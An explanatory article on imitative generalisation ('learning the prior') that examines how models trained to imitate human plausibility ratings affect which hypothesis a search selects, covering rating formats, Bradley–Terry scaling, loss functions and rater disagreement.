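# Replacing human plausibility raters with learned models: assumptions, sources of error, and effects on the final predictions

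## Where a learned model takes over from human raters

Machine learning usually works by fitting a model to examples with known answers and then running the model on new questions. Imitative generalisation, also called "learning the prior", is a proposal to use human judgement to get from the old examples to the new questions. People judge how plausible a general account of the examples is, and how plausible each known answer would be if that account were true. An algorithm searches for the account that does best on both counts, and people then use that account to answer new questions. Paul Christiano set out the idea in *Learning the prior* (2020), and Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) turned their joint work at OpenAI into a procedure with explicit steps.

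The procedure needs far more judgements than people can give, so a model trained on a sample of human judgements supplies the rest. The quality of the final answers therefore depends on how closely the model's judgements match those people would have given.

### A dataset too large to read

Christiano considers a set D of questions with known answers and a set D′ of new questions. In his example, D is a record of forecasts from the last few years, and D′ contains questions about the coming years whose answers matter for planning. The two sets may differ in kind because the coming years may not resemble the last few.

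The standard approach is to fit a neural network to D and run it on D′. Many functions fit D about equally well, and technical details determine which one training finds. It may be the one with the smallest weights or the one that gradient descent reaches most easily. These functions give similar answers to questions like those in D but can disagree badly on D′, and small weights don't make a function agree with what a sensible person would have concluded from D. Christiano considers this a safety problem as well as a waste of data.

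Barnes worries about oversight because developers can only train a model on questions that people can answer. A model trained that way may keep giving human-like answers even where it has learned enough to give better ones. Its overseers would then approve plans without the knowledge they need to see what is wrong with them. She wants the answer a person would give after learning from all the data the model has learned from.

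Christiano builds up to the hard case from two easy ones. If D and D′ are both small and human-level forecasts are good enough, we don't need machine learning. We can hire someone to read D, learn what they can from it, and forecast each question in D′.

Now suppose D′ is too long for anyone to work through, but D is still short enough to read. A person who has read D can forecast a random sample of D′, and a model trained on those forecasts can fill in the rest. The person has already applied the lessons of the past to the future, so the model only has to extend the person's forecasts from one random part of D′ to another. These cases are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that the cases the model is trained on, checked on and used on are all random draws from the same pool.

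A reader of Christiano's post asked whether this only moves the problem back a step, since the model that copies the forecasts is itself a neural network with the same odd bias toward some functions over others. Much depends on Christiano's reply that one can draw as many samples from the new questions as one wants, and that neural networks work fine when the cases are i.i.d.

In the case Christiano cares about, D is large too. It might contain billions of examples, while a person has time to read only a few pages, so no one can absorb D and use it to forecast D′. Christiano proposes searching for a hypothesis, z, that captures the lessons of D in a few pages. In the forecasting example, z might contain some explicit methods for extrapolating trends, a few background assumptions, and guesses for a range of empirical quantities. A person can judge how believable z looks on its face, and can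 also assume z is true and say what it implies about a single question. No one has to think about more than one data point at a time.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

To choose among all the pages one might write, Christiano scores them using a method from Bayesian inference, the standard theory of how evidence should change beliefs. *Model 16*, a tutorial on Bayesian models of learning, introduces the theory with a headache and three possible causes: dehydration, a brain tumour and indigestion. Each cause has a prior, which is its probability before one considers the headache, and a likelihood, which is the probability of a headache if that were the cause. A tumour could well cause a headache, but few people have tumours. Indigestion is common but seldom causes headaches. Dehydration has both a high prior and a high likelihood, so it is by far the most probable of the three.

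The probability of an explanation after one has taken the evidence into account is its posterior. Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood. With many data points, and on the assumption that they are independent of each other once z is given, the likelihoods multiply:

P(z | D) ∝ P(z) × Π P(y | x, z)

Here x is a question, y is its known answer, and the product runs over every pair in D. Multiplying thousands of numbers below 1 soon gives a result too small to handle, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn products into sums. A log probability is 0 for a certainty and falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of 3 nats corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), an exposition of the idea, goes by this route to Christiano's objective,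 which is to find the z that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Both terms come from human judgments. The first is the human prior, H_prior, which is how plausible people find z before seeing the data. The second adds up the human likelihood, H_L, which is how plausible people find answer y to question x if they assume z. The data enter only through the known answers, so a hypothesis z scores well on D to the extent that people relying on it would have thought the right answers probable.

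It is unclear whether z represents a distribution of beliefs or a single hypothesis. Christiano wrote that it represents a distribution, for instance the belief that some quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 3. The first term then measures how far that distribution departs from what the person believed beforehand. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a single best hypothesis, because its author could not see how the published descriptions would produce anything else. This reading is easier to work with, and both readings demand much the same of the raters.

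### Two questions and three models

In Barnes's version, people answer two questions: "how plausible is z?" and "how plausible is y as an answer to x, assuming z?" Each answer is a plausibility rating. An imitator is a model trained to reproduce such ratings, and her procedure uses three imitators.

1. Raters answer the first question for a sample of hypotheses, in practice by comparing pairs of them. Developers train the prior model, M_prior, to output the log probability that people would assign to any hypothesis.
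2. Raters answer the second question for question-and-answer pairs from D. Developers train the likelihood model, M_L, to output the log probability that people would assign to an answer, given the question and the hypothesis.
3. A search looks for the z that maximises M_prior(z) + Σ M_L(x, y, z) over all of D. As the search moves on, raters supply fresh ratings for the hypotheses it has reached, and developers retrain both models.
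4. People receive the winning hypothesis and use it to rate answers to a random sample of D′. Developers train the final predictor, M_test, on those ratings, and M_test answers the rest of D′.

The first two imitators are needed only during the search, and M_test is kept afterward. Barnes separates M_L from M_test so that each has its own i.i.d. task, M_L on questions from D and M_test on questions from D′, although she expects all three imitators to share weights in practice.

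Barnes replaces people more thoroughly than Christiano had described, by including a learned predictor of the person's judgement from the start. Christiano's version uses one learned model, f, for the likelihood on both sets of questions, but a person supplies the prior before each evaluation of a hypothesis in the search. He remarked that this might be fine, or that one might need a learned predictor of the person's judgement.

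With the predictor in place, the search optimises two models' predictions of human judgements instead of the judgements themselves. Let z* denote the hypothesis that scores highest on the true human ratings, and ẑ the one that scores highest on the imitated ratings. The search returns ẑ, which people then use to label D′. If the models imitated people perfectly, ẑ would be the same as z*, but imperfect imitation can make them differ.

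In reply to a commenter on the 2020 post, Christiano argued that storing facts about the data does not help the likelihood model M_L in training, because its target is what the human would say, not the correct answer. The commenter had raised the concern that M_L, a large network exposed to D, would learn those facts itself and make z unnecessary. Training on human answers keeps the knowledge in z, where people can read it, but it also means that M_L should copy human mistakes. If people who assume z would misjudge a photograph, a good likelihood model would misjudge it too.

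### Huskies on snow, huskies on grass

Barnes uses the example of labelling dog photographs by breed. Her raters know what dogs are and what a breed is, but they cannot name or recognise all the breeds, and no guidebook exists. D is a set of labelled photographs, and D′ is a set of unlabelled ones. Every husky in D happens to be standing on snow, while some of the huskies in D′ are on grass.

The hypothesis z is a set of written instructions covering all the breeds. Consider two entries for the husky. One describes a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other tells the rater to answer "husky" whenever the lower half of the picture has many white pixels. Both fit D equally well. The design of a typical neural network is unlikely to favour the first, so a network fitted to D may well fail on a husky in a meadow. Even people who have never heard of huskies find the first entry far more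 believable, because they know that breed names refer to animals and not to the ground under them.

Some invented numbers show how the score reflects this. Suppose D contains 100 photographs of huskies, and people who assume either entry give the label "husky" a probability of 0.9 for each photograph. Suppose they also rate the plausibility of the wolf-like description at 1 in 100 and that of the white-pixel rule at 1 in a million.

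| Entry for "husky" | Log prior | Log likelihood, 100 photographs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −4.6 | −10.5 | −15.1 |
| White pixels in the lower half | −13.8 | −10.5 | −24.3 |

The likelihoods cancel, so the prior favors the wolf-like description by 9.2 nats, or odds of 10,000 to 1. Raters then apply that description to D′. When shown a husky on grass, they answer "husky", though they would have said no if they had used the white-pixel rule.

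The prior enters the score only once, but the likelihood enters once for every photograph. Suppose the white-pixel rule is a little easier to apply, so that people who assume it give "husky" a probability of 0.95, where the other description gets 0.9. Each photograph then moves the score about 0.05 nats in favour of the rule, and about 170 photographs cancel the other description's lead. If D contains a greyhound on snow, by contrast, people who assume the rule might give its true label a probability of only 0.05, where the other description gets 0.9. That one photograph would lower the rule's relative score by 2.9 nats. So the human prior decides between hypotheses that fit D about equally well, but it gives little protection against a silly hypothesis that fits noticeably better. The larger D is, the smaller the advantage per photograph needed to outweigh the prior.

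Barnes expects correct answers on D′ as long as the models can learn the human prior and likelihood from plenty of i.i.d. samples. That is reasonable in her example because she has made the two entries tie on D. She acknowledges that nobody needs the scheme for dogs, since one could give the raters a guide. It would be useful for subjects where no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to infer from a few examples.

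### How many ratings a search needs

In an interview with Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Barnes described a procedure that would be possible with as many people as needed and plenty of their time. People would determine the prior for each hypothesis and the likelihood of each data point under that hypothesis. They would go through as many hypotheses as possible and keep the best one.

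A small search with 10,000 hypotheses and 10,000 data points needs 10,000 prior ratings and 100 million likelihood ratings. At 30 seconds each, the likelihood ratings would take about 833,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person. Christiano imagined a D with billions of examples, and even one billion would require ten trillion likelihood ratings for the same 10,000 hypotheses. Ten thousand hypotheses is also very few, since each is a page of text and changing a single sentence makes a new one.

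Nearly all of the rating work goes into the likelihood. If a rater spends ten minutes reading and judging each hypothesis, 10,000 prior ratings take under 1,700 hours, which a small team could manage, so Christiano reasonably left open whether a person could supply the prior directly. The last step also takes little time, since every rating for M_test concerns the one winning hypothesis. Testing each hypothesis on a random 300 data points would reduce the total to 3 million ratings, or about 12 working years. But a sample of that size can easily miss a difference of a few hundredths of a nat per data point, and over the whole of D such differences decide which hypothesis wins.

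In the same conversation with Filan, Barnes explained the general method of imitating human raters in connection with debate, a training method in which two models argue and a human picks the winner. Instead of having people judge every debate, developers can train a reward model on a sample of human verdicts, use its output in place of further verdicts, and update it as the debates change.

Imitative generalisation remains a research proposal. Barnes told Filan that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work", only impractical versions that seemed to point in the right direction. But one part of it, replacing human raters with a model, is already routine. Developers and researchers have language models grade summaries, essays and chatbot replies that they would once have sent to human annotators, often without training the grader on any particular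 group's ratings. Researchers can therefore already study much of what they would want to know about M_prior and M_L, even if imitative generalisation never becomes practical.

### Assumptions behind the substitution

Christiano idealised the raters in his formula. He wrote that, for studying the optimisation problem, one can basically treat the human "as an oracle for a reasonable prior", and that researchers would have to relax this later, as in other work on learning from people. This is a fair way to divide up a hard problem, but it relies on four assumptions, each of which can fail independently.

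People have to be able to give the ratings. Barnes calls it unreasonable to ask anyone for the probability of a hypothesis outright, so raters make comparisons instead. The likelihood question is also odd, because a rater who thinks the white-pixel rule is absurd must still answer as though it were true. Otherwise, the ratings will mix the prior with the likelihood, which the formula keeps separate.

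Raters also have to be consistent. The formula contains one human prior, with one value for each hypothesis z. Different raters will give different values for the same z, and the same rater may give a different value a week later. A model trained on all their ratings learns some blend of them, and the formula doesn't specify whose prior that blend is.

The imitator must also be capable of learning the ratings. Barnes concedes that a model may fall short even with plenty of i.i.d. examples. How the answers generalise would then depend on both human and machine capabilities, which brings back some of the machine influence that the scheme was meant to remove.

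Finally, the imitator has to stay accurate on the inputs it is used for. For M_test this looks manageable, because raters can label a random sample of the questions it will be given. M_prior and M_L have no fixed pool of hypotheses to sample from, because the search chooses which hypotheses they score next based on the scores they have already given.

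## How the rating format and the training loss decide what is learned

Raters in Barnes's procedure judge how plausible a hypothesis is. Developers have to choose the format of those judgments, which could be a number, a mark on a scale, a ratio or a choice between two options. They also have to choose a loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. The search adds an imitated log prior to a sum of imitated log likelihoods, so both must be in nats, but most common rating formats and losses don't guarantee that.

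### What each way of asking loses

The direct way to collect ratings is to ask for a probability, which would lose no information if raters could state it accurately. Barnes thinks this is too much to ask of people, and the design of the form can make it harder. If the form accepts only whole percentages, a rater has to enter 0% or 1% for anything rarer than 1 in 100, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

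Verbal scales are much easier to use. For *STRIVE* (2026), a study of how models generate and evaluate graded plausibility, eight annotators rated 120 sentences on four marks from "Clearly Plausible" to "Clearly Implausible", and none used the "Cannot Decide" option. But verbal scales lose distinctions at the ends. Suppose the lowest mark covers everything at 1 in 100 or below. The wolf-like description of a husky, at 1 in 100, then gets the same mark as the white-pixel rule, at 1 in a million, which erases the 9.2-nat difference between them. If the rule fits each photograph 0.054 nats better, it then wins after one photograph instead of about 170.

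For likelihoods, the top of the scale matters more, because a good hypothesis makes most of the known answers probable. If the top rating covers every probability from 0.9 upwards, it can't distinguish 0.9 from 0.95, a difference of 0.054 nats per data point, or about 540 nats over 10,000 data points.

Ratings also have an order but no fixed spacing. *STRIVE* therefore analyzes them with a Friedman test, which uses only their ranks within each set of sentences. A search can't rely on ranks alone because it has to add the ratings up. Someone must choose how many nats separate "Clearly Implausible" from "Somewhat Implausible", and the raters' answers don't determine whether the gap should be 1 or 5.

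Christiano suggested that people might find it easier to report the ratio of two priors than either prior alone. If a rater says that z is 20 times as likely as z′, their log priors differ by about 3 nats. The search needs only these differences, so a ratio is enough because it preserves their unit, even though it omits the absolute level. But a ratio of 10,000 to 1 is hardly easier to judge than a probability of 1 in 10,000.

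Barnes prefers the least demanding format, in which raters only pick the more plausible of two options. A short derivation shows what this format loses.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a rater picks each hypothesis with a probability proportional to P(z)^β, where P(z) is how likely the rater thinks z is and β is a positive number that measures how closely the choices follow those beliefs. Then the probability of preferring z to z′ is

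P(z)^β / [P(z)^β + P(z′)^β]

Dividing the top and bottom by P(z)^β gives

1 / (1 + exp(−β[log P(z) − log P(z′)])) = σ(β[log P(z) − log P(z′)])

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. With β near 0 the rater is tossing a coin. With β at 1 the odds of each choice equal the odds the rater believes in, and with a very large β the rater always takes the likelier option.

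To fit the model, developers have a network give each hypothesis a score s(z) and minimise −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)) over the collected choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same loss for reward models. With enough comparisons, the predicted frequencies match the raters' frequencies only when the score differences equal β[log P(z) − log P(z′)]. So the fit recovers

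s(z) = β log P(z) + c

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the data can't determine a constant c added to every score, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains. This doesn't harm the prior, because c shifts every hypothesis equally and so doesn't change which one ranks highest.

That holds only if the comparisons connect all the hypotheses, directly or through intermediate ones. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, gives the example of a dataset in which poems are compared only with poems and code only with code. Those comparisons don't determine how the poems' scores relate to the code's.

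The likelihood model can have the same gap. If raters only compare data points under one hypothesis at a time, each hypothesis gets its own unknown constant, but the search also compares hypotheses with each other. Developers can correct for this when the two options are "yes" and "no" to a single question, because those probabilities must add up to 1, but not when the options come from different questions. Barnes has raters compare pairs of data points or pairs of hypotheses, but her description doesn't specify this detail.

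### An unknown β can change the winner

Multiplying the log prior by β would also do no harm if the search used nothing else. But the search adds the prior to log likelihoods. Suppose the human prior favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B by 20 to 1, or 3 nats, and the data favour B by 2 nats. A should win by 1 nat. What happens depends on how consistent the raters are:

| β | How often raters pick A over B | Lead the model learns for A | Winner once the data count |
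|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 1.5 nats | B, by 0.5 nats |
| 1 | 95% | 3 nats | A, by 1 nat |
| 2 | 99.8% | 6 nats | A, by 4 nats |

Any β below two thirds makes B win. The raters hold the same beliefs in all three rows.

The choices alone aren't enough to determine which row applies. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes the problem for a model of one person's weights on several rewards, where multiplying the weights and the randomness of the choices by the same number doesn't change any choice probability. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes the ambiguity there. Requiring the prior probabilities of all the hypotheses to sum to 1 fixes c but not β. Whatever β a developer assumes, they can get a valid prior by dividing the scores by β, exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

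Barnes cites *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) as her template for learning from comparisons. Its method includes rescaling the reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1, which is reasonable in reinforcement learning because developers can tune the strength of the reward separately. If M_prior were rescaled this way, its outputs would no longer be in nats. For example, if the log priors in a pool of hypotheses had a standard deviation of 8 nats, rescaling would cut the prior to an eighth of its proper weight.

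If M_prior and the likelihood model both learned from comparisons with the same β, the whole score would scale by one factor and the right hypothesis would still score highest. But comparing two pages of background assumptions is a different task from comparing two answers to one question, and raters are unlikely to be equally consistent at both, so β probably differs between them. Converting yes-or-no comparisons into probabilities also distorts the probabilities unevenly. With β at 0.5, a belief of 0.9 comes out as 0.75 and a belief of 0.95 as 0.81, so the gap between them grows from 0.054 to 0.081 nats, while the gap between 0.9 and 0.05 shrinks from 2.9 to 1.4 nats.

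Raters who always pick the likelier option cause a different problem, because their choices reveal only the order of the hypotheses. Any scores in the right order fit those choices, and spreading the scores further apart always lowers the loss slightly. The final numbers then depend on when training stops and how strongly it penalises large weights. Christiano designed the scheme to keep such technical details from determining the answer.

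The size of the gap can therefore be estimated only from how often raters pick the less likely option, which they rarely do when the gap is wide. If 100 choices all go the same way, the true rate of opposite choices is probably below 3%. With β at 1, the gap is then above 3.5 nats, but gaps of 4 and 9.2 nats would both fit this result. Measuring the husky gap by comparisons would take a chain of intermediate hypotheses a few nats apart, and the errors at each step would add up.

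All of this assumes one β for every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which consistency varies between pairs. Raters choose A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5%, and B over C 62%. A beats both of the others, yet the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, with scores of 0.33 for B, 0.27 for A and 0 for C. This happens because B's clear win over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. The paper also shows that if β can differ freely from pair to pair, any values that agree with the direction of the majority choices can reproduce the choice frequencies exactly. The distances in a fitted prior therefore depend as much on the assumption of a constant β as on the raters.

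### Ways to pin the scale down

One remedy is to ask raters to compare a hypothesis with a lottery whose odds are known. A rater chooses whether "z is true" or "I draw a red ball from this urn" is more likely, and the researcher varies the share of red balls. When the two are equally likely, the rater should pick each half the time for any β, since σ(0) = 1/2. The share of red balls at which choices split evenly is therefore P(z). Comparing two lotteries would not work, because raters can calculate which is likelier and pick it every time, however unsure they are about hypotheses.

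The other choices determine β. Suppose raters split evenly when the urn has 1 red ball in 100, and 69% of them prefer the urn when it has 5 in 100. The change from 1 to 5 red balls raises the log-odds of drawing red by about 1.6 nats, and the change from 50% to 69% raises the log-odds of preferring the urn by about 0.8 nats, so β is 0.8/1.6, or 0.5.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) suggests lottery choices as one way future work could collect cardinal feedback, which records how much better one thing is, not only which is better. In its experiments, models trained on cardinal feedback produced answers that people preferred and did better on preference benchmarks. However, preferences between answers aren't judgements of plausibility, and using urn lotteries to rate plausibility has two further problems. People have little feel for the difference between 1 red ball in 100,000 and 1 in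 a million, and many hypotheses will never be settled, so nobody can pay out bets on them.

Developers could instead collect stated probabilities for a subset of hypotheses and compare them with the fitted scores. If two hypotheses have stated odds of 20 to 1 and scores 1.5 apart, β is again 0.5. This resembles the calibration layer that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends for turning reward scores into probabilities. Such layers are usually fitted to outcomes, such as whether an answer was correct. M_prior's target is what people believe, true or not, so β would have to be fitted to the stated probabilities themselves. If people rounded their numbers or avoided extreme ones, β would be wrong as a result.

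We can't choose the right weight on the prior for huskies on grass by holding back part of D and keeping the weight that predicts it best. That would tune the prior for questions like those in D, where the white-pixel rule does as well as the wolf-like description.

The most promising approach is probably to have raters make quick comparisons for most hypotheses, and answer urn questions or state odds for a few hundred of them. Those few hundred would have to span the whole range of probabilities that the search will cover, because a β estimated on hypotheses between 1 in 2 and 1 in 50 is of little use for a hypothesis at 1 in a million.

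### What the model copies when raters differ

Even with a perfect rating format, raters give different ratings to the same hypothesis, partly because they know different things and partly because of noise. The model usually has to output a single rating, and the training loss determines which one.

With squared error on probabilities, the loss for ratings r₁ to rₙ and model output m is the average of (m − r)². Its slope is 2(m − r̄), where r̄ is the arithmetic mean of the ratings, so the loss is smallest when m equals that mean. Squared error on log ratings is smallest at the mean of the logs, and converting that back to a probability gives the geometric mean. With absolute error, raising m increases the error on every rating below it and reduces the error on every rating above it by the same amount, so the best output is the median. With cross-entropy on the full set of answers, the model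 outputs a probability for each possible rating, and the loss is smallest when those probabilities match the shares of raters who gave each one.

For a hypothesis that one rater puts at 0.5 and another at 0.01, the results are:

| Loss | What the model learns | Output for ratings of 0.5 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on probabilities | Arithmetic mean | 0.255 |
| Squared error on logs | Geometric mean | 0.07 |
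| Absolute error | Median | Anything from 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy on all answers | Distribution of ratings | Half on 0.5, half on 0.01 |

The two means differ by 1.3 nats. The arithmetic mean is always at least as high as the geometric mean, and the gap grows as the raters disagree more, so squared error on probabilities favors disputed hypotheses. This disputed hypothesis scores 0.9 nats higher than one that both raters put at 0.1 if the arithmetic mean is used, but 0.35 nats lower if the geometric mean is used.

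Barnes's recipe trains M_prior and M_L to minimise a loss on the logs of the human ratings, but she doesn't specify which loss. If it is squared error, the models learn the geometric means of the ratings. The search adds logs, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. So if every rater rated everything, each hypothesis would get the average of the scores it would have had from each rater separately, and the search would choose the hypothesis with the best average. This would at least make it clear whose prior the search is using.

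The drawback of computing the loss on log ratings is that very low ratings have a large effect on what the model learns. The log of zero is minus infinity, so a single rating of zero makes the loss infinite for any finite output. Developers would have to replace zeros with some small number, and the result depends on which. Suppose nine raters give 0.1 and a tenth rater gives 0. If zeros become 1 in 1,000, the model learns 0.063. If they become 1 in a million, it learns 0.032, and at 1 in a billion, 0.016. The danger is greater in the likelihood because D is so large. One careless zero on one data point would eliminate a hypothesis that had done well on all the rest, and even with a floor of 1 in a million, that zero would lower the hypothesis's log likelihood by nearly 14 nats.

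Absolute error avoids this because it trains the model to predict the median, which in the ten-rater example is 0.1 wherever the floor is. The median of an odd number of ratings is also the same on either scale. But the median ignores how far the minority disagrees. If 45% of raters think a hypothesis is absurd and the rest give it 0.1, the model still learns to predict 0.1.

Pooling comparisons across raters produces another kind of average. Suppose one rater believes A is 20 times as likely as B, another thinks they are equally likely, and both choose with β = 1. Together they pick A about 73% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of 0.98 nats, whereas the average of their log odds is 1.5. The fit treats disagreement among consistent raters as inconsistency, so disagreement reduces the weight of the prior in the same way as a low β.

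### Learning the whole spread of ratings

If a model learns the distribution of ratings, developers can compute the mean log rating or the median after training instead of choosing between them beforehand. They can also see where raters disagree. Cross-entropy is a suitable loss because minimizing it brings the model's distribution closer to the raters'. It equals the entropy of the raters' distribution, which the model can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the raters' and is zero only when the two are identical.

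*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers trained on the full distribution of labels with classifiers trained on the majority vote. The data were judgements about whether one sentence follows from another (ChaosNLI), ratings of politeness, and labels for ambiguous images. Training on distributions cut the KL divergence by 13%, 16% and 32% respectively. The paper's headline figure is an average cut of 32%, but this seems to be the image result alone, as the three average about 20%. Accuracy held up on all three tasks and rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI, which has 100 raters per item.

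They also argue that reversing the KL divergence would make a model collapse onto one answer, so with raters split 60, 30 and 10%, it would put all its probability on the first answer. That is wrong for a model that can output any distribution, because the reversed divergence is also zero at a perfect match and is 0.51 nats at the collapsed answer. The direction matters when the model can't match the raters exactly.

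Most hypotheses in a search will get only a handful of ratings, so the observed distribution will be a poor estimate of the real one. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained on one rater's label at a time, drawn afresh for each pass through the data. They prove that the expected loss is the same as with cross-entropy on the full distribution. On an image dataset with the labels cut to five per image, this method lowered the cross-entropy against the full set of raters from 0.586 to 0.560. With all the labels available, the two methods both scored about 0.51, and majority-vote training did far worse at 0.73. The gain with few labels is based on five training runs per setting, too few for it to stay statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The proof is more useful for M_prior, because it lets developers train on individual ratings and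 still aim at the distribution.

Plain cross-entropy ignores the order of the points on a rating scale. If every rater chooses 2, a model that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 3 has the same cross-entropy as one that splits it evenly between 2 and 6. Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far, gives the two models different scores, 0.5 and 2. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of Learning with Disagreements, a series of competitions on predicting how people's judgements vary. The organisers used Wasserstein distance to score predictions of sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6 and of ratings from −5 to 5 for how closely two questions paraphrase each other.

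In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model using that distance as the loss. On a one-dimensional scale, it equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two cumulative distributions at each point on the scale. The model reached a distance of 0.800 on the sarcasm data, against 0.831 with a loss based on another divergence. On the paraphrase data, the distances were 1.59 and 1.68, but the results varied by about 0.1 between runs. They acknowledge that a model trained on the competition's own measure ought to do better on it.

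That loss discards the spread in ratings when a prior model's hypotheses get one rating each. At each mark, it compares the model's cumulative probability with either 0 or 1, depending on where the single rating fell. Absolute error is lowest at the median, so the model learns to put all its probability on the median mark. Squaring the differences fixes this, because the error is then lowest at the average, which is the true share of ratings at or below each mark. The target can be rough even with several raters. Ignatev and colleagues point out that four people using an 11-point scale leave most marks empty, and that strict scoring against such a target may penalise a smoother prediction that is closer to general opinion.

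The three best entries in that competition predicted each rater's answer and built the distribution from those predictions, according to Leonardelli and colleagues. A learned model that worked this way would give developers the most freedom, since they could combine the predicted answers however they liked. But every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether the method works for new raters.

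### Comparisons on plausibility ratings

The closest match to the ratings M_L has to learn comes from a 2026 task in SemEval, an annual set of language-processing competitions. Raters read a five-sentence story containing an ambiguous word and judged how plausible a given meaning of the word was, from 1 to 5. In one story, a man saves up for an anniversary and buys his girlfriend a ring, and the meaning "a characteristic sound" for "ring" gets a 1. At least five people rated each item, and the competing models had to predict the average rating.

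The teams disagree about which loss works best. *Rating Plausibility of Word Senses in Ambiguous Sentences Using Multi-Architecture Analysis* (Jain, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinal regression, which treats the ratings as ordered categories, improved on standard regression by 17.3%. *ConTexT at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Faisal, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trained on the distribution of ratings and concluded that this matched people better than predicting a single score. *YNU-HPCC at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Bai, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tried ordinal methods and separate outputs imitating individual annotators, but got its best results from plain squared error on the average rating.

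The last result is expected in a competition about average ratings, since a model trained with squared error learns to predict the average. The teams also used different underlying models and training procedures, so their results can conflict without any of them being mistaken. The conflict suggests that the choice of loss matters less for predicting an average than the individual results imply.

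*NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Wu, Markchom and Liang, 2026) tested a loss that ignores any error smaller than the standard deviation of the raters' answers. The version with this tolerance did slightly better on development data, though it also differed in other settings. On the test set, adding the tolerance lowered the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.492 to 0.435, which the paper attributes to overfitting during model selection. The tolerance would be a poor choice for M_prior anyway, because if ratings of a disputed hypothesis average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the model can output anything from 2 to 4 without penalty.

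*Sabancigroup4 at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Büyükbaş, Benli and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that suits the search better. The model predicts a mean and a spread, and the loss treats the ratings as draws from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. If trained on log ratings, such a model would output the log of the geometric mean and a measure of how much raters disagree.

None of these comparisons tests whether the ratings are in nats. The task measured success by how many predictions fell within one standard deviation of the average rating, and by Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every gap between predicted log priors doesn't change the Spearman correlation, but in the 20-to-1 example it makes B win instead of A.

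## Why human raters disagree with each other and with themselves

The SemEval teams had to predict the average rating from at least five people because people who read the same story rarely agree. These differences, which researchers often call noise, have several causes. The same person may answer differently on another day. Two people may hold the same belief but use the scale differently, or they may hold different beliefs. Most people may also make the same mistake, which is easy to overlook because it causes no disagreement.

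### What averaging can remove

We can write a rating as a sum of four terms:

rating = true value + shared bias + rater effect + random error

Nobody can look up the correct prior, so we need to define "true value." Tversky and Kahneman (1983) note in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people with different knowledge may rightly assign different probabilities to the same event. We therefore define the true value as the log probability that a careful reasoner would give a hypothesis, using only the knowledge that all the raters share. The shared bias is the difference between that value and the average rating. The rater effect is the difference between one person's usual rating of the hypothesis and the average, and the random error is whatever changes when the same person rates it again.

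The rater effect includes differences in how raters use the scale and in what they believe. A generous rater may score every hypothesis half a nat higher, while a rater who has kept huskies may differ from the others only on hypotheses about huskies. Having a rater compare two hypotheses cancels the first kind of difference, because the half nat is added to both, but not the second.

Suppose the shared bias for some hypothesis is 2 nats, rater effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, and random errors have a standard deviation of 1 nat. Averaging then has these effects:

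| Ratings averaged | Error from rater effects and random error | Total error, including shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | 1.8 nats | 2.7 nats |
| 25 ratings by the same person | 1.5 nats | 2.5 nats |
| One rating from each of 25 people | 0.4 nats | 2.0 nats |
| One rating from each of 1,000 people | 0.06 nats | 2.0 nats |

Asking one person repeatedly shrinks only the random error, and only if they have forgotten their earlier answers. Asking more people shrinks the rater effects too. The shared bias stays at 2 nats, a factor of about 7 in the odds, however many people answer.

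Bias does harm when it favours one kind of hypothesis over another, but a bias that is the same for every hypothesis is harmless, like the constant c in a Bradley–Terry fit. Which biases are shared also depends on who is rating. If all the raters are American graduates, a mistake peculiar to American graduates becomes part of the shared bias, and hiring more of them won't expose it.

### Reliability and the noise ceiling

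Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that would recur with fresh raters. Let V be the variance, across hypotheses, of the true value plus the shared bias. Let W be the variance of the rater effect plus the random error. The reliability of a single rater is then

ρ = V / (V + W)

This is also the correlation we should expect between two raters, since V is all that their ratings have in common. Averaging n raters divides W by n, so the reliability of the average is V / (V + W/n). Replacing W with V(1 − ρ)/ρ gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

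ρₙ = nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a single-rater reliability of 0.5, the average of five raters has a reliability of 2.5/3, or 0.83.

This sets the noise ceiling, the highest correlation an imitator can be expected to have with the average rating. A perfect imitator would output the true value plus the shared bias, without the noise. Its covariance with the average of n raters is V, and the two standard deviations are √V and √(V + W/n). Dividing the covariance by their product gives a ceiling of √ρₙ. With five raters, the ceiling is √0.83, or 0.91. With one rater it is 0.71, and with 20 it is 0.98.

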